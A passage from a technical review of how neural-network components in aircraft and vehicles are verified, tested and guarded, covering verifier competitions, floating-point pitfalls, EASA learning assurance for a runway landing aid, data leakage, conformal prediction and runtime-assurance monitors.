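One set of questions uses classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make robustness proofs succeed. Their most accurate network for one standard collection of small photographs labelled 85% of test images correctly. A slightly smaller network, at 84%, did best on proofs. For 66% of the images, the winning verifier proved that this network's label was right and would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so even a perfect verifier could prove at most about 73%.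 On the remaining images, the network was wrong or a small change could make it wrong. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 8/255, the proved share was only about 35%. Faster verification won't fix this, because the networks themselves are not robust enough.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program, and it can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the runner-up, vibecheck, had none. Two researchers created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

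The competition is better at exposing false alarms than false proofs. Tools must supply the input for any counterexample they report, and the organisers run it through the network. They don't have to supply their proofs, and a false proof usually loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. The results don't show whether this is a real advance or a bug. The people who set those questions had removed the ones with known counterexamples, and warned that the remaining set might not reveal false proofs. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers in other parts of the competition.

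The organisers include some questions with answers known in advance, but the better long-term remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check, so that engineers only have to trust the checker. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can already do this for several types of network. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou's own checker uses rounded arithmetic, and that a checker using exact arithmetic is more reliable but slower. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require certificates from every competitor.

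### The Boeing network

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table that contained the right advice for each situation. A collision-avoidance network from Boeing learned by trying out manoeuvres in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. It received a reward for returning to its original course and a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft. The network had eight inputs and two layers of 64 ReLU units, and its output set how fast the aircraft turned. It had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft when Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) analysed it in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*.

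They described six encounters in which they knew what the aircraft should do, such as turn left when another aircraft is dangerously close and approaching from the right. Marabou found outputs that contradicted their expectations in five of the six. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), it did confirm one expected behaviour, that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

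Liu and colleagues also examined the moment when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. They derived a formula for how the distance changes, and considered only situations in which the aircraft could still turn fast enough to stop the distance from shrinking. They used Marabou to check whether the network could fail to make that turn. Marabou found failures at every sampled angle to the other aircraft. Liu and colleagues thought the likely cause was that the simulator rarely produced these situations, so the network had little training in them.

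They then tested robustness around five inputs, each made up of values mostly on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. At one input, changing the values by 0.02 was enough to switch the network's command from a strong left turn to a right turn. An aircraft that receives such commands might swing back and forth.

Each counterexample describes a single moment, and the network could correct its course later, so the counterexamples don't show that the aircraft would have collided. But developers can add these exact situations to the training, and a few test flights would be unlikely to find them all. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues similarly used a verifier called Venus on two other Boeing systems, to find the conditions in which the systems operate safely or counterexamples where they don't.

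Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, thought that this kind of evidence could support small networks even at Level A if they take only a few sensor readings with known limits. A proof over the full range of those readings could help fill the gap left by structural coverage and traceability. Cofer excluded networks that process images. Even for a small network, a proof rules out only the unintended behaviour that someone thought to describe. Engineers can avoid this limitation if they have a complete reference to compare the network with, such as the ACAS Xu table.

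### Proving the wrong property

Proving every ACAS Xu property would not show that the aircraft will stay apart, because each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked a property closer to that goal in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They calculated the regions in which each piece of advice is safe, then used Reluplex to check whether networks trained on a simplified collision-avoidance policy ever gave advice outside its safe region. They found thousands of counterexamples.

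*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) describes a way to verify whole encounters. A verifier determines which advice the network could give in each small region of positions and speeds. A model of how aircraft move then determines every place the two aircraft could be a moment later, and the calculation repeats. This proved some networks safe, but only for aircraft that respond to advice within assumed limits. When the researchers loosened those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) applies the same general approach to five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and finds them safe in every scenario it proposes.

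Engineers also have to translate real quantities into the numbers a network reads, which can introduce errors. For example, an input may be "yes" or "no", coded as 1 or 0. Verifiers run faster if they allow every value in between, but they may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which can never occur. Such a false alarm is less dangerous than checking a region that leaves out real situations. Some inputs to the Boeing network depended on one another through a sine, which Marabou couldn't represent, so Liu and colleagues fixed one of the angles in each analysis. Their proofs therefore don't cover the angles they didn't analyse.

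The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that several people in the field consider specifying properties harder than verifying them. The competition results give some support to that view, at least for small networks. Computers can now check the ACAS Xu properties in seconds, but choosing properties that together ensure a safe flight still takes expert knowledge of aircraft.

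### Proofs about tiny regions

For images, the regions are often too small to cover much of what a camera will see. One set of competition questions is about whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The winner solved 99 of the 100 questions, but a real robot's camera will move much further than a hundredth of a millimetre.

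The usual robustness region is also tiny. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If each number may change by one step up or down, the region contains at most 3³⁰⁷² images, about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images of that size. Most of the others are meaningless noise, so the fraction exaggerates the problem. A more useful measure is how many of the images the network will actually encounter lie inside a verified region. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody usually has a precise mathematical definition of the images it will encounter. Engineers therefore tend to put small regions around the examples they already have, and the proofs don't cover the gaps between those regions.

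Another approach is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. In one competition benchmark, a generator network draws the view from a car using five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the stated distance. The property is therefore defined over narrow ranges of five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The winner answered 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

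A region defined this way is much more relevant to driving because it can describe a range of distances to the vehicle ahead. But as with a driving simulator, engineers need separate evidence that the generated pictures resemble what the car's camera sees, and here the generator is itself a trained network.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

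SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger value of the function. In the usual 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller result, 0.93749994. So even a mathematically correct proof that the function never decreases does not hold for the program that computes it.

Adding the same three numbers in a different order can also give a different total. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify the order of operations, so one file can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who exploited rounding to build backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it assumes exact arithmetic. The competition's organisers don't penalise a reported counterexample whose output comes within 0.0001 of violating the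 property, because the verifier and the organisers' software may round differently.

For many properties, engineers can allow for rounding by proving slightly more than they need. If they can show that rounding never changes a network's output by more than 0.001, then proving that the exact output is at most 2.499 guarantees that the real program's output is at most 2.5. The two-unit network easily meets this stricter limit, since its true maximum is 2. But a margin doesn't help with a property like "never decreases", which even the smallest error can break. Bounding the total rounding error of a large network on a particular chip is also hard. Using whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers removes some of these difficulties but requires different verification methods.

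Rounding seems to change few answers in small networks. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of networks from an earlier competition into C, a programming language common in embedded systems. Of 208 properties that had counterexamples in the original networks, 206 still had a working counterexample in the C version. This is reassuring about counterexamples, but running a few inputs cannot show that a proof about the original network still holds for the C version.

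### Running software verifiers on network code

The direct solution is to verify the program that will run. Engineers already have tools that verify C programs, including their rounding, so this is also the most literal test of the "just software" position. Manino and colleagues ran eight established software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property and an expected answer, and each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

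On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. More than a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones. All five of the study's authors help develop ESBMC, although they ran the published version unchanged.

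The results got worse as the programs got larger. The average tool solved 42% of the programs that contained a single layer, but only 3% of those that contained a complete network for a control task, such as docking a spacecraft. No tool solved any of the 35 programs in another set of complete networks. These networks have no more than a few hundred units, and specialised verifiers regularly handle much larger ones.

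The researchers supplied the missing code for mathematical functions in the 180 programs that needed it. This removed many of the wrong answers from two tools but added few right ones overall, so the missing code wasn't the main obstacle. Newer versions of the tools haven't improved steadily. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 right and none wrong.

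This counts against the "just software" position. A neural network is code, and software verifiers accept it as input, but they can't reliably check more than about one layer. Specialised verifiers succeed by using the network's regular structure, but they ignore the details of the arithmetic to do so. An engineer can therefore often prove properties of a large network as a mathematical function, and sometimes of a small piece of the real program, but seldom of a whole network as it will run. Manino and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches by adapting linear bounds and branch-and-bound to floating-point code.

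Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the missing connections are largely a problem of programming languages. They want engineers to be able to state a requirement once, in terms of the real system, and have software translate it for training, for the verifier and for the final program. They list five features that this would need:

- a specification language with a precise meaning
- a reliable translation between real quantities and the network's inputs and outputs
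- a link between the verified network and the code that runs
- certificates that a separate program can check
- training that aims at the stated property

They found no tool with all five, and α,β-CROWN, which went on to win in 2026, had none. The specification format that most verifiers used had no formal definition, and expressing a robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines. Developers have since made progress on the first item. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties involving several networks, and every set of questions in the competition's main track was available in it.

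## Evidence from data where no formula states the requirement

A verifier needs a property to prove, and nobody can write one that defines what a runway looks like. When the requirement is "recognise a runway", labelled examples have to serve as the specification. The training algorithm uses them as its target, and testers use them to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the evidence for the component can be no better than the examples.

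The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, have worked out a process called learning assurance for controlling the examples and how engineers use them. EASA has since built it into its guidance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps in the shape of a W. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down one side from requirements to code and up the other from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. The W has two dips because engineers in effect build a learned component twice. They train a network and check it, then turn it into a program for the aircraft's computer and check that too.

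In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) applied this process to a prototype landing aid for small aircraft, in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration. They were describing Daedalean's own product, but they openly acknowledged the limits of their evidence.

### The steps, applied to a runway

The landing aid uses a camera under the wing. One network finds the runway in the picture, and a second takes a small crop around it and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from those numbers and the runway's known width.

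The team began by defining the operating domain. The aid had to work between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from a hard, marked runway, on a descent path of 2.5 to 8 degrees, in daylight and with at least 4 km of visibility. They turned this into requirements on the data. For example, the second network had to handle images with brightness between 30 and 140 and sharpness above 4.5. A computer can check these limits, but they only define which images are valid inputs, and a person still has to supply the right answer for each image.

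The team collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and generated another 30,000 by simulation. Labelling took about 20 seconds an image, or more than 1,100 hours in all. A separate team did the labelling, and the developers inspected a random sample of each batch, which they could accept or reject but not correct. These controls matter because a systematic labelling error is an error in the specification. The network would learn it, and a test would not reveal it if the test labels contained the same error.

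The next check is whether the data are complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the operating domain, while representative data also contain each condition about as often as it occurs in use. The landing aid's data were neither, because they included no desert airfields, no runways wider than 50 metres and too few images in poor weather.

Before training starts, engineers choose the performance measures and targets. They then train candidate networks and compare them on validation data (in the machine learning sense of images kept out of training). Each time they adjust a network because of its validation score, those images become a little more like training data. The process therefore requires a third set of images, the test set, which the engineers don't use until they have chosen a network.

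Engineers run the chosen network on the test set and study its errors, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and repeat the evaluation there. The second evaluation can reveal problems that the first can't. In flight trials in Florida in 2021, the prototype's computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds, and the aid briefly lost the runway during sharp turns.

The last step specific to learning is an independent check that the test data stayed out of development and that all the data match the requirements. Daedalean stores each data set and network with a digital fingerprint and a record of its sources, so a reviewer can trace any network back to the original images. But the team used the validation images instead of assembling a test set for this project, because the design was still changing and labelling a test set would have cost too much. The project therefore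 shows how the process works, but not that a network can pass it.

### Leakage between training and test data

The validation images came in several groups, so comparing the groups shows how much a score depends on which images engineers hold back for validation. The table gives errors in one of the six numbers, the distance in the picture from the runway's near end to the point where its sides would meet. Balduzzi and colleagues measured these errors partway through training, so the finished network may have done better.

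| Images held back from training | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors were below (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from flights used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 |
| Whole approaches to Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| Whole approaches to an airfield in Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Whole approaches to Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 |
| All approaches to certain runways | 17.3 | 312.5 |

The network never trained on the random test frames, but the camera took six pictures a second, so a test frame may be almost identical to a training frame taken a fraction of a second earlier. Information about the test answers then gets into the training data, which is called leakage. The median error was more than ten times larger on runways the network had never seen, and the team concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the familiar ones.

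All of these scores are correct, but the first row applies to flights nearly identical to those in the training data, and the last to landings at new airports. Developers who split their images at random and report only the first score will greatly overstate how well the aid works at new airports. They can avoid this by testing on whole runways left out of training, or on whatever other unit will be new to the system in service.

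Holding back whole runways doesn't help if every runway in the collection shares the same misleading feature. A network may learn to rely on that feature instead of the runway, because the feature gives the right answer throughout the data. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that nothing in the training forces their network to use only the runway. It might also use the lights beside some runways that show pilots their descent angle. If every runway in the training data had such lights, the network might fail at one without them.

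To look for shortcuts, the landing aid's developers blurred parts of each picture and measured how much the estimated position changed. Blurring the runway nearly always changed the estimate more than blurring the background, as it should. But at Buochs, the network relied more on the surroundings as the aircraft got closer. The method can reveal when a network relies on suspect features, but Balduzzi and colleagues caution that using the right features doesn't guarantee good performance on new images.

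### How many images a test needs

Suppose that test images are independent random draws from the conditions of real use, and that each answer is simply right or wrong. Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the rate measured on n images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Testers choose the chance d of being misled that they are willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to d gives the number of images they need:

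n = ln(2/d) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(2/d) is about 3.69. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) takes about 18,400 images. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 1.84 million, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data. The formula works for a network of any size or design. Testers who see no errors can use the failure-free formula, which needs far fewer samples.

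But successive video frames are not independent. The errors of the landing aid's second network stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames, so a 90-second approach yields about 30 independent samples instead of 540. Meeting the two targets would then take roughly 600 and 61,000 approaches. At the same rate, the 200,000 real images amount to only about 11,000 independent samples, too few for even the one-point target.

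The number of airports matters more than the number of images for a claim about unfamiliar airports. In a simplified case, the aid either works or fails at each airport. If all 14 airports had been chosen at random and reserved for testing, the formula would give the share of airports where the aid fails only to within 36 percentage points. More approaches to the same 14 wouldn't narrow that range.

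Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a related guarantee for the network's average errors. They assumed they had a million test images with the same averages as their validation images, and left out one runway on which the errors were biased. The calculation illustrates the method, but it can't support a claim about runways in general because it excludes a runway where the network did badly. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 professionals would need about six weeks to label them.

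Some researchers try to avoid large test sets by deriving a limit on the network's error from its training data and complexity. These generalisation bounds tend to be very loose for large networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound for an ImageNet photograph classifier that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5%, while the measured accuracy was 65%.

### When the test data don't match operation

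All these guarantees depend on the test data matching the conditions of use. Conditions missing from the test set can undermine them as much as conditions that arise after testing, such as the new scooters that a pedestrian detector was never tested on. If 2% of real approaches happen in missing conditions, a network with a measured error rate of 0.1% could, in the worst case, be wrong about 2.1% of the time. Another million images of the usual conditions wouldn't lower that figure, because they wouldn't show how the network performs in the missing ones. Engineers therefore also need evidence about which conditions their data cover.

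Combinatorial coverage is one way to measure this. Engineers list the conditions that matter, divide each into a few settings, and count how many combinations of settings appear in the data. Ten conditions with five settings each give about 9.8 million complete combinations, too many to collect. But the ten conditions form only 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,125. One image covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all.

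Full pairwise coverage guarantees that every listed pair of settings, such as snow with a low sun, occurs at least once. It will expose a fault only if the fault depends on no more than two of the listed conditions and appears whenever they occur together. That is often plausible for conventional code, where a branch may mishandle a particular pair of settings. Pairwise coverage gives less reason to trust a network, which can be right about one snowy image and wrong about another.

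The landing aid's developers measured how well their images covered three aspects of the aircraft's position. They divided each aspect into ten ranges, which gave 1,000 combinations, and about 70% of these contained at least one image. The figure depends heavily on the number of ranges, since a single range for each aspect would have given 100%. Most of the empty combinations were dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent from well off to one side.

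The 70% counts training and validation images together, so the gaps are in both. The network had no real examples to learn from in those situations, and poor performance there couldn't lower its validation score. Simulated images can fill such gaps, but engineers then have to show that good performance on simulated images carries over to real ones.

### Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

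A network that reports how far off it might be gives the rest of the system a chance to react. The landing aid combines four networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. Each one gives an estimate and a variance, which is the square of its expected error. The combined variance is

average of the four variances + variance of the four estimates

The first term allows for pictures that are hard to measure, such as one of a distant, blurry runway. The second grows when the networks disagree, which often happens on inputs unlike their training data. This second term helps only if the four networks make different mistakes, and the team noted that a full assessment would have to show that they do.

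Such estimates are calibrated if errors fall within the stated ranges as often as they should. For normally distributed errors, about 68% should be within one standard deviation. In the measurements described earlier, 76% were within it on random frames from familiar flights, so the stated ranges were slightly too wide. On runways the network had not been trained on, only 27% were. The ranges were too narrow where the errors were largest, and a system that relied on them would have had too little warning. The figure for Brno was 28%, although the network had been trained on other approaches there.

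Conformal prediction gives a more formal guarantee and doesn't assume that errors follow any particular distribution. Engineers take n labelled examples that they didn't use for training, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, they choose the error at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. With 2,000 examples, this is the 1,901st error. The system then reports each estimate as a range of plus or minus q. The range will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time even if the network is bad, but a bad network's ranges will be too wide to be useful.

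The guarantee requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. It also holds only on average across inputs, so a system could reach 95% overall and still fail on every foggy approach if fog is rare.

Balduzzi and colleagues didn't use conformal prediction, but their error figures show what would happen if this assumption failed. Calibrating on random frames from familiar flights would have given a margin of about 18.3 pixels. The median error on unseen runways was 17.3 pixels, so the nominal 95% range would have contained the right answer only about half the time. Calibrating on unseen runways would have restored 95% coverage, but with a margin of more than 300 pixels.

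### Detecting inputs from outside the domain

During the Florida trials, the landing aid briefly tracked a river as the aircraft cruised between airports. Two bridges across the river looked like the ends of a runway. The developers had planned a detector for inputs outside the operating domain, but it was unfinished and they had switched it off.

Some of the planned checks are conventional programs. One compares the aircraft's approximate position with a runway database and could show that no runway should be in view. Others measure brightness, contrast and sharpness. Another check rejects an image if the combined variance from the four networks is too high.

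The team tested the variance check on validation images and on pictures that the first network had wrongly identified as runways. At the limit they chose, they report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Judging by how these figures change with the limit, recall is the share of real runways that the check accepted, and precision is the share of accepted images that contained a runway. A looser limit would have raised recall to 99.1% but lowered precision to 87.6%. The runways that the check wrongly rejected were hard to see, very distant or very close.

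These are good results for one kind of unfamiliar input, false detections that the team had already collected. The check may miss other kinds because it only detects high uncertainty, and the calibration figures show that the network can be confident and wrong on a runway it has never seen. Engineers can therefore use the check as one safeguard among several, but they can't rely on it to catch every input to which their test results don't apply.

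In the trials, a parallel runway came into view first on two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway, and the aid never locked on to the right one. More encouragingly, its uncertainty was very high both times, and it gave no guidance. For a pilot who can see the runway, losing the aid is a much smaller problem than following a wrong path. An aircraft landing itself would need another way to land or a safe way to abandon the approach.

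### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find out which methods could support learning assurance in practice. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, published in May 2024, reports mixed results.

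The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools it tried could isolate even some of these factors, partly because most had been designed for other purposes. The methods still helped to organise an assessment, but experts had to interpret the results, and no single method was enough. Tools for classification were reasonably well developed, but those for tasks such as transcription were much less so.

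A deeper difficulty may remain even with better software. To measure completeness objectively, engineers would have to know the full range of conditions the system could encounter and how often each occurs, which nobody knows for a camera outdoors. Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because a network needs extra examples of rare conditions to learn them, but adding those examples makes the data less like normal operation. Engineers can partly address this by enriching the training data, keeping the test data in realistic proportions, and testing the rare conditions separately.

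Generalisation bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks, which adds some confidence that their test performance will hold on new data. The results for deep networks were inconclusive, and some measures meant to indicate good generalisation tended to get worse as generalisation improved. The bounds therefore help most with networks like those for ACAS Xu, which engineers can often check by formal proof anyway, and least with the large networks that perception needs.

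The MLEAP Consortium also found a large gap between the scores developers usually report and what a finished system needs. A damage detector with 95% accuracy might miss small dents at random or miss every lightning strike of a certain kind. The score would be the same, but a second inspection designed to catch random misses might not catch systematic ones. The consortium therefore wants developers to study how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed and whether the surrounding system can handle them.

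Nobody has settled how much of this evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA, 2024) lists what a US regulator should expect to see, including data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but leaves open how much evidence each level of criticality should require. This matters for the landing aid because its developers put the guidance function at Level C when it advises a pilot and at Level A when it lands the aircraft by itself.

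## Limiting what an unverified component can do

The landing aid's developers had too little data to show that it could land an aircraft by itself, and collecting more would be slow and expensive. Designers can instead build the rest of the system so that it stays safe when a learned component is wrong. In runtime assurance, the learned component issues commands while a simpler program, the monitor, checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, the monitor switches to a fallback, such as braking. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback by conventional means, and the safety argument doesn't depend on the learned component being right.

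Air forces already use this design with a person in place of the network. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system lets the pilot fly freely until it predicts a crash, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites this system as a working example and describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

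### What engineers have to prove

The central claim is that from every state inside the boundary, the fallback keeps the system safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a precise version. A state is inside the boundary if a system that starts the fallback there

- stays within its safety limits at every moment for a stated time T, and
- by the end of that time has reached a condition in which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

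Without the second requirement, a manoeuvre that avoids a hill for ten seconds and then stalls the aircraft would count as safe. If both requirements hold and the monitor always acts in time, the system stays within its safety limits, whatever the learned component commands.

Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 2 m/s every second. For speed v, delay τ and braking b, the shuttle needs a distance of

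vτ + v²/(2b) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 2) = 5 + 25 = 30 metres

The monitor therefore has to act while the obstacle is still at least 30 metres away. To see why this is enough, let d be the remaining distance, so that d − v²/(2b) is the margin left over after braking. While the shuttle brakes, d and v²/(2b) both shrink by v metres per second, so the margin stays constant. If it isn't negative when braking starts, the shuttle stops at or before the obstacle.

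The proof is only as good as its assumptions. The table adds complications one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Assumption | The monitor must act at |
|---|---|
| Exact sensors, constant speed during the delay | 30 m |
| The sensor may overstate the distance by 3 m | 33 m |
| The learned component may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay | 38.5 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 69 m |

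The obstacle also has to appear while the shuttle still has room to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the shuttle is already outside the boundary and no monitor can stop it in time. On a dry road with exact sensors, it could stop within 15 metres only if it were travelling at about 6.8 m/s or less. The designers must therefore decide what could appear, and where, before they can set a safe speed.

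Aircraft are harder because they can't stop. Singletary and colleagues used a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as the fallback for a modified F-16. Their software repeatedly simulated this turn from the current state to find out how close the aircraft was to the boundary. In September 2024 they tested it at Edwards Air Force Base with a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. They reported success at all 14 test points.

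Fourteen successes alone couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof. The proof covers a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point flying without wind. In this model the g-force could never exceed its limit, but in flight it did, by fractions of a g. This did no harm, but it shows why engineers should set the monitor's limits tighter than the real ones. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes real-world tests in which neural networks controlled drones standing in for spacecraft, while a monitor enforced limits on position and velocity.

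### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace and Boeing tried runtime assurance on a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). The safety requirement was to keep the aircraft on the pavement, preferably without stopping on a runway unnecessarily.

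Three monitors estimated the same distance without a neural network. One used satellite navigation, one used conventional image processing to find the centreline, and one added up measured accelerations from the last good position. A selector chose the estimate with the smallest likely error. Another program, the contingency manager, then commanded normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs were correct. A fourth monitor, much like the landing aid's uncertainty check, tested whether the camera images resembled the training data. Its result helped determine when normal taxiing could resume.

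The team created faults by training networks on incomplete data. One network was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These faults are realistic because gaps in training data often cause networks to fail, and the monitors didn't need to identify the cause. But two examples can't establish how often the monitors would miss a fault.

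This design offers a way around the aviation requirement to show that software has no unintended function, which developers can't meet by tracing a network's weights or measuring code coverage. The network may still have unintended functions, but the monitors and fallback prevent them from endangering the aircraft. Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because satellite navigation and a runway map already give the aircraft's position. In such cases, the network improves performance but isn't essential to safety.

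### Collision avoidance in flight

The team then moved on to a harder task, avoiding other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing network for this task. Like the one that Liu and colleagues analysed, it was trained by reinforcement learning, in this case over about three years of simulated flight. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that it couldn't work without a safety layer.

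The network produced a route of 20 points spaced 20 seconds apart rather than moving the aircraft's controls directly. This made a safety layer easier to build, because another program could check the route before the aircraft followed it. Boeing demonstrated the system in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, near Moses Lake in Washington state.

According to Cofer, Collins added runtime assurance for flight demonstrations in which a second aircraft acted as the intruder. A conventional planner produced a backup to the network's route. A monitor predicted both aircraft's paths, assessed whether each route would keep them far enough apart, and selected one. The test cases included ordinary encounters from various directions, a deliberately defective network and a moving storm cell. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer says the flight demonstration used these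 techniques to "guarantee the absence" of unintended behaviour.

That guarantee depends on predicting what the other aircraft will do. Boeing trained its network on intruders that don't react or change their plans, and Collins's stated goal was to keep the aircraft apart under certain assumptions about traffic. If an intruder turns unexpectedly, both the network's route and the backup route may become unsafe.

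A fallback can't prevent every conflict. Osipychev and colleagues found that in most of the network's simulated failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Those encounters began outside the boundary, so switching to another planner wouldn't have helped, though an earlier warning might have.

### Trusting the guard instead of the network

Bloomfield and Rushby give the most complete argument for designing systems this way. They distinguish three ways to make a system dependable: avoid faults, tolerate the faults that remain, or limit the harm from failures and recover. Conventional flight software relies mainly on avoiding faults, which assessors can confirm only if they understand the software almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for learned components at present, so they want engineers to expect faults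 and design the system to tolerate them.

Under the "dependability" perspective, engineers therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on guards (monitors and backups) that they can understand. A safety argument can then support a strong claim about the whole system while assuming little about the learned component. Engineers have long taken much the same approach when they had to use commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

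People who take the "trustworthiness" perspective instead seek assurance for the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby object that they often misjudge how much harm a failure could do and therefore how much confidence they need. But Bloomfield and Rushby place real designs on a spectrum between the two perspectives, according to how much the safety argument relies on the learned component behaving well.

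They also concede that the dependability perspective can't always do without learned components, because a guard needs to know what is happening around the system. Conventional navigation is enough for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area. But a driverless car's guard has to know where the pedestrians are, and on a busy street only learned perception can provide that in detail. If the guard checks the car's plans against the car's own picture of its surroundings, it will overlook any pedestrian the detector missed.

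Perception can fail even after the sensors detect something. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same problem.

The table compares some of the designs that Bloomfield and Rushby consider for a driverless car.

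| Guard | Depends on learned perception? | Assurance for the whole car |
|---|---|---|
| Checks planned actions against the car's own picture of the road | Yes | None, because the picture may be wrong |
| Same, but two different perception systems build the picture | Yes | Weak |
| Conventional emergency brake with a simple sensor, such as radar | No | Strong, for the hazards it can detect and handle |
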